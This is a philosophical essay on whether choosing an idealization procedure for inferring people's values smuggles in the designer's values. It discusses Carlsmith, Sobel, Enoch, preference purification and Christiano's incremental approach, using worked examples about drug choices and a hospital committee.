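The second premise would be false if all reasonable procedures eventually led to the same verdicts. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith treats this as a hope and offers no evidence for it. He is more confident that the procedures would lead to partial agreement. His possible idealized selves may disagree about a great deal, but few would want to fill the world with helium or eat as many bricks as they could.

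When two idealization procedures partly agree, choosing between them affects only the judgments on which they differ. Suppose both procedures rank four outcomes of an operation, and both favor cures and consent, but one gives priority to the cure and the other to consent.

| Rank | Cure has priority | Consent has priority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cured with consent | Cured with consent |
| 2 | Cured without consent | Not cured, with consent |
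| 3 | Not cured, with consent | Cured without consent |
| 4 | Not cured, without consent | Not cured, without consent |

The procedures agree on five of the six pairs of outcomes. Whoever selects the procedure therefore decides only whether a cure without consent is better than a failed operation with consent.

How much agreement we find depends on which idealization procedures we include. Carlsmith hopes the procedures will converge once obvious missteps are excluded, but people may disagree about what counts as a misstep. A week in his bliss machine might persuade judges that comfort outweighs everything else. If we exclude the machine because we dislike that result, we have used our values to produce the agreement.

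Agreement also wouldn't prove that the verdict reflects the original people's values. Carlsmith imagines an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of him as they become fully informed, whatever precautions they take. All his informed selves would then agree, but he might still think something had gone wrong.

### Choosing a procedure without consulting the person

Carlsmith considers three ways to defend a choice of procedure, and each tests the third premise. One is to find a procedure that is best regardless of what the person thinks of it.

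Full information is the strongest candidate for an idealization that assumes no values. If there is no independent truth about value, someone who knows every fact has nothing left to learn, so they have no reason to put off deciding. But Carlsmith describes someone who has little interest in the truth, and whose way of deciding involves closing off inquiry and keeping certain comforting falsehoods. A procedure that informs this person anyway gives knowledge more weight than they do.

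Information also doesn't resolve conflicts between values. A patient who knows everything about both drugs still has to weigh memory against nausea. Carlsmith starts from David Hume's view that people can't work out what to want for its own sake from facts about the world alone. If that is true of the facts people know now, it is also true of all the facts together.

So the procedure needs rules for resolving conflicts, such as how far a simple principle should override a strong intuition. Carlsmith credits Nick Beckstead with suggesting that we borrow these rules from fields where we can check the answers. For example, if simple theories tend to be true in physics, we might prefer simple theories in ethics. Carlsmith replies that we value simplicity in physics because it leads to accurate theories. If there is no independent truth about value, ethical theories have nothing to be accurate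 about, so this reason for preferring simplicity doesn't apply.

The same difficulty affects proposals to simulate many copies of a person who argue, bet and vote until they reach a conclusion. The copies need rules for debating and voting, and different rules can produce different winners. It also affects any list of traits for the judge. A designer who wants the judge to be calm has to explain why calm judgments count for more than excited ones, which the facts about calm and excitement don't explain.

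### Using the procedure the person endorses now

Another option is to let the person choose the idealization procedure. If a patient trusts the conclusions she reaches after a night's sleep and a talk with her sister, the agent predicts what she would conclude then. The procedure then reflects her values, not the designer's, which seems to me the most direct answer to the charge.

But people can be as divided about idealization procedures as they are about everything else. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to use the best voting rule to decide. Someone's choice of procedure might also depend on something arbitrary, such as the weather or what they had for breakfast.

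Even if a person clearly chooses one idealization procedure, there must be a reason for that choice to take priority over her other attitudes. Harriet wants her coworker to suffer and wishes she didn't want this. Most people would side with her wish, but both attitudes are desires, and that one is about the other doesn't show that it should take priority. The same question arises if she values consistency but could achieve it only by giving up something else she values.

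This option also makes it impossible to be wrong about procedures. Suppose a patient's rule is to believe the first doctor he meets and then stop asking questions. If that doctor doesn't know that drug B damages memory, the rule keeps the patient from finding out. But people do revise such rules. If they learn that a way of reflecting would make them give up something they cherish, they may decide that the way of reflecting is at fault.

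### Why self-approval is too cheap

We could try to correct such mistakes by asking which procedure the person would choose after idealization. But we would need another idealization procedure to find that out, and a reason for choosing it.

We can't end the regress by checking whether people endorse a procedure after going through it. Let s₀ be the actual person and f(s₀) the person who comes out of procedure f. The procedure passes the test if f(s₀) endorses f. If f brainwashes people into valuing nothing but paperclips, they will afterwards think that paperclips are what matters and that f helped them see it, so f passes. Almost any procedure could pass if its last step made people grateful for it. The test can still expose a procedure that people regret having gone through, but passing it is not evidence that the result reflects what s₀ cared about.

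Adding supervision doesn't end the regress either. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself who think for a thousand years and take no step that another ten copies would reject after a thousand years of their own. He can't see why it should be ten copies rather than a hundred, or why the supervisors shouldn't have supervisors. A good enough procedure would do for everyday decisions, but the output of this one is supposed to define what is valuable for him, so the possibility of a better procedure casts doubt on the definition.

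Carlsmith responds by treating idealized selves as advisers. One of his friends was distressed that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith says the friend is free to reject that self, even if every idealization procedure leads to it. An agent built on this view would report what the idealized selves recommend and let the actual person decide whether to follow that advice.

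### Enoch's watch

Sobel's defense of informed desires was a reply to David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005). In Enoch's example, as Sobel recounts it, it makes sense to check a watch's battery before using it to tell the time, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, a watch with a dying battery would be as good as any other. Likewise, if people's desires make things valuable, there seems to be nothing for improved desires to get right. Enoch suspects that theorists idealize because relying on actual desires leads to embarrassing answers, and he considers this ad hoc. He makes an exception for theories that are openly meant to revise the ordinary understanding of value.

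Sobel replies that there is an independent fact to get right, namely what each option would be like. A patient who wants drug B because she wrongly thinks it will leave her memory intact doesn't, in a sense, want drug B as it is. Correcting her belief lets her desire respond to the actual drug. Sobel adds that anyone hoping to rig the outcome would be foolish to choose full information, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

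Enoch defended his objection against Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But on the narrower question of how to choose a procedure, Sobel's reply still weakens the third premise, because it justifies accurate information without ranking the options. The reply justifies only accuracy, and Sobel accepts that an idealization loses this rationale if it can't promise an accurate view of the option. A designer can therefore use it to justify telling judges about the memory damage, but not to justify making them impartial or removing desires they dislike, unless those changes help them see the drugs more accurately. The philosopher Dale Dorsey similarly argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles can be.

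Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, compares reasons with colors. Suppose being green just means looking green to ordinary perceivers in normal light. Color then depends on perceivers, yet someone looking at lettuce under a red lamp can still be wrong about its color. Idealized conditions make sense here because they separate how things seem from how they are. On Jurjako's account, talk about reasons likewise needs only the possibility of error, so it can use idealized conditions without assuming a truth independent of everyone's responses.

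Critics have questioned the comparison with color. Jurjako reports Attila Tanyi's objection that revising our view of color changes little of importance, whereas reasons might lose their force if they depended on us. Sun (2026), in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, suspects that people use the concept of a moral reason to talk about things that matter regardless of anyone's attitudes. He asks why we should revise the concept instead of dropping it if nothing matters in that way. Jurjako expects moral practices to survive the revision because people would still need rules for living together.

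A designer can leave that dispute open, because an agent can predict a judgment without a theory of what "reason" means. The comparison with color has a different weakness for the designer. People largely agree that daylight is a good light for judging colors, and they rarely have much to lose if they are wrong, but they have no comparable agreement about the right conditions for deciding how much memory is worth. Jurjako leaves his own notion of rationality somewhat open for people to refine and negotiate, which may answer Enoch but doesn't determine which procedure the designer should use.

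Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, thinks a simpler theory is enough. Reitsma and Jurjako disagree about Bernard Williams's example of someone who wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink petrol by mistake. As Jurjako describes Reitsma's view, the person's actual desire for gin already explains why they shouldn't drink the petrol, so we needn't ask what an idealized self would want. Jurjako replies that saying what is advisable for the drinker already involves taking a better-informed point of view. On either view, an agent can correct the mistake without changing the drinker's goal. But Reitsma has to say which desires are basic, and Enoch has asked of a similar theory why some desires should count and others not.

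If there were an independent truth about value, the conclusion of the four-step argument wouldn't follow, because a designer who selects a procedure would be guessing how to find that truth rather than supplying it. But the designer would have no independent way to check the guess. In the comments on his essay, Carlsmith says he used to think of idealization as a provisional theory that would do reasonably well whether or not there is such a truth. If there is one and idealized attitudes always find it, predicting them leads to the right answer. If they sometimes miss it, they are still the person's best attempt.

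### Purified preferences in economics

Economists have a parallel dispute. People's choices often depend on details that seem irrelevant to their welfare, so it is hard to infer from those choices what is good for them. A common solution is to base policy on an estimate of what people would choose if they made no mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in "Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent", call this preference purification. They argue that it treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that economists have no good psychological evidence that such an inner agent exists.

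For example, someone in a cafeteria might choose cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. Seeing a dessert first may simply make the diner want it more. The diner could know everything about both desserts, reason perfectly, and still have a preference that depends on the display. An economist may instead assume that the display causes a mistake, and that a diner free of mistakes would always prefer the same dessert.

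The disease problem shows how much the result depends on what counts as a mistake. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a model that AI researchers often use to infer preferences from choices, in which an option's probability grows exponentially with its expected utility. With two options, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one of them is then proportional to its advantage in utility. Let v be that advantage for the program that would save 200 people, in units that make the two equal, and suppose that each wording adds an error e. The approval rates of 72% for the wording about lives saved and 22% for the wording about deaths then give

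ln(0.72/0.28) = 0.94 = v + e(saved)

ln(0.22/0.78) = −1.27 = v + e(deaths)

These two equations have three unknowns, so the economist needs another assumption.

| Assumption about the errors | Purified advantage v | Purified approval |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording about deaths causes an error | 0.94 | 72% |
| The wordings cause equal and opposite errors | −0.16 | 46% |
| Only the wording about lives saved causes an error | −1.27 | 22% |

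All three rows fit the data perfectly, and asking more people the same two questions wouldn't distinguish them. This is a small case of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found in separating what people value from the mistakes they make. Requiring the purified preferences to be coherent doesn't distinguish the rows either, because each row is coherent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If people do this only when they read the question, there may be no earlier preference v to recover.

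A defender of purification can reply that some mistakes are clear. If diners took the cake because a label wrongly said it contained no nuts, an economist could correct for the label without deciding how much they ought to like cake. Sobel makes the same defense, but it doesn't apply to the cafeteria display.

### Describing new facts in old words

A second circularity, which neither Carlsmith nor Sobel discusses, arises when the facts come from a new world model. To inform a judge about a fine state, someone has to describe it in terms the judge understands. That description is a translation from the new model into the old one, and the judgment was supposed to guide that translation.

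Suppose the old model has one variable for whether a patient is conscious. The new model replaces it with two, one for activity across the whole brain and one for activity in the areas that process pain. The two usually rise and fall together, but under a new drug, C, only the pain areas are active. The agent could tell the judges that the patient is unconscious with some remaining nerve activity, or that the patient is conscious of pain and nothing else. If 80% of judges accept the state under the first description and 5% under the second, whoever chose the description has largely determined the verdict. Neither description is plainly false, because the word "conscious" was never meant to cover this case.

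As in a survey, states with the same description also share a cell, regardless of what the judge values. The agent could avoid this by listing every number in the new model, but the judge would not know how to react to the list.

The agent can settle part of the translation without using anyone's values. If both models make the same predictions about pulse rates and hours, the agent can keep using those words. De Blanc's matching method and Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents could help identify such terms. Comparing predictions helps less with a word like "conscious", because the new model has two variables where the old one had one, and the people who used the word never had to say which they meant.

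Teaching the judge the new model is better. The judge could study recordings of both kinds of brain activity, guess how patients will respond, and learn from the errors. The designer can test the judge's understanding without mentioning values, for instance by checking whether the judge predicts patients' responses about as well as the agent does. The judge can then react to the two variables directly, and nobody has to decide beforehand whether a patient under drug C counts as conscious.

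This avoids the circularity as far as the judge can follow the lessons. The judge goes through the same change of world model as the agent and supplies the translation by deciding how their values apply to the new variables. The agent has to predict that decision rather than assume it.

The teacher still has some influence. A course that begins with patients who cry out during surgery may lead to a different verdict on drug C from one that begins with sleepwalkers, even if both groups of students predict patients' responses equally well. A designer could have people with opposing views prepare separate courses, and treat any verdict that depends on the course as unsettled. That won't help with concepts that no human could learn, such as those of Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self. For those, the designer would first have to make the judge more intelligent, and justify the procedure for doing so.

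### Whether present ratings escape the charge

The four-step argument works almost as well with "survey design" in place of "idealization procedure". Suppose that 60% of doctors and 30% of patients accept drug B. If both groups count equally, the acceptance rate is 45%. If every person counts equally and there are 99 patients for each doctor, it is about 30%. No value-free fact determines which weighting to use. Designers also have to choose the question, and they face the same difficulty in describing drug C to people who know only the word "conscious".

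Even surveys involve a little idealization. Researchers commonly exclude people who fail an attention check, reasoning that careless answers don't express what people think. This is sensible, but it gives attentive judgments more authority than inattentive ones.

Someone might reply that actual attitudes are the default and only departures from them need justification. According to Sobel, Enoch says this about theories that ground value in desires. These theories are appealing because they connect people's good to the people themselves, and Enoch thinks actual desires do this best. Sobel answers that people don't usually feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. For example, visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and don't regard the desires they form as a result as alien to them.

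Sobel is right about this, but the visitors chose to ask, and they can ignore the answer. An agent that acts on people's predicted informed judgments without consulting them removes both choices. It would preserve them by asking people whether they want the information and whether they accept the advice.

Present ratings are therefore open to the same charge, but they make it easier to find out how much the designer's choices matter. A critic can repeat a survey with other raters or another wording, using several hundred ratings per state, but can't repeat a thousand years of reflection.

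### Small steps that each approve the next

In a comment on *On the limits of idealized values*, Christiano agrees that self-approval is not enough and suggests taking small steps, where the actual person approves a modest improvement in their situation, the improved person approves another, and so on. A brainwasher can easily get someone's approval after brainwashing them, but this rule would require getting it beforehand.

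Christiano has ordinary improvements in mind, such as removing the risk of extinction or ending some destructive conflicts. People who are busy surviving or competing are badly placed to work out what is good, and he would often trust people without those pressures to decide how idealization should continue. He expects the method to lose its value quickly, once a few steps have dealt with the most urgent problems. People would then face hard questions about which further idealizations are best, and eventually about what is good.

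Keeping the number of steps small also limits drift. Suppose someone divides 100 points between goals, giving 80 to memory and 20 to comfort, and approves any change that moves no more than one point. After six steps, memory still has at least 74 points. After 60 steps, it could have as few as 20, and the original person might be appalled, even though somebody approved every step. Requiring the original person's approval at every step would prevent this, but it would also block improvements that they can't yet understand.

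Christiano concedes that even simple steps involve value judgments. He doesn't think of a human being as a single coherent entity, so different steps can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires. He finds this easier to see in groups, where an early step can change who has power. For example, suppose five members of a hospital committee give priority to memory and four to comfort. They all agree that members who have had surgery should count double, because they know what it is like. Three of the four who favor comfort have had surgery, but only one of the five who favor memory has. This reasonable step, which everyone approved, turns a 5–4 win for memory into a 7–6 win for comfort.

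In his reply, Carlsmith accepts that it is reasonable to defer to people idealized in this way, including on how to continue. The method puts people in a better position to decide, though neither writer claims that it defines what is good. A designer can value that better position without believing that the steps are neutral.

### Vicious circles and declared assumptions

An idealization procedure is viciously circular when its designer has to know the verdict before running it. A designer who chooses a procedure because it favors drug A, and then cites its verdict as evidence for drug A, has learned nothing from the judges. The rule that false beliefs about the drugs shouldn't count is a value assumption, since it gives informed desires more authority than uninformed ones, but a designer can adopt it without knowing which drug people will prefer.

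The four-step argument therefore overstates its conclusion. Choosing a procedure supplies some of the values, and the people who go through it may supply the rest. To estimate the procedure's share, a designer could put different people through the same procedure and the same people through different procedures. For example, one person might start out caring most about memory and another about comfort.

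| Procedure | Person who cares most about memory | Person who cares most about comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a full account of both drugs | Chooses A | Chooses B |
| Talks with a range of former patients | Chooses A | Chooses B |
| Spends a week in the bliss machine | Chooses B | Chooses B |

The two people reach different verdicts in the first two rows, but the bliss machine leads both to choose B, so the preference for comfort probably comes from the machine. Agreement alone would not be suspicious. If drug B turned out to be lethal, both people would presumably reject it after reading the account or talking with patients, because the fact matters to each of them.

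A designer can run this test only with procedures that people can carry out or that an agent can predict reliably. For other procedures, it helps to choose the procedure before anyone knows which option it favors, as the testers in Sobel's ice-cream example can do by working blind. This prevents deliberate rigging, but a designer who values calm may still choose calm judges without noticing that this favors some options.

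Stating the assumption lets others look for such effects. The hospital committee could have calculated the effect of double votes before adopting them. Some members who favored memory might then have objected, and the committee would have had to argue openly about whether experience of surgery should outweigh a majority.
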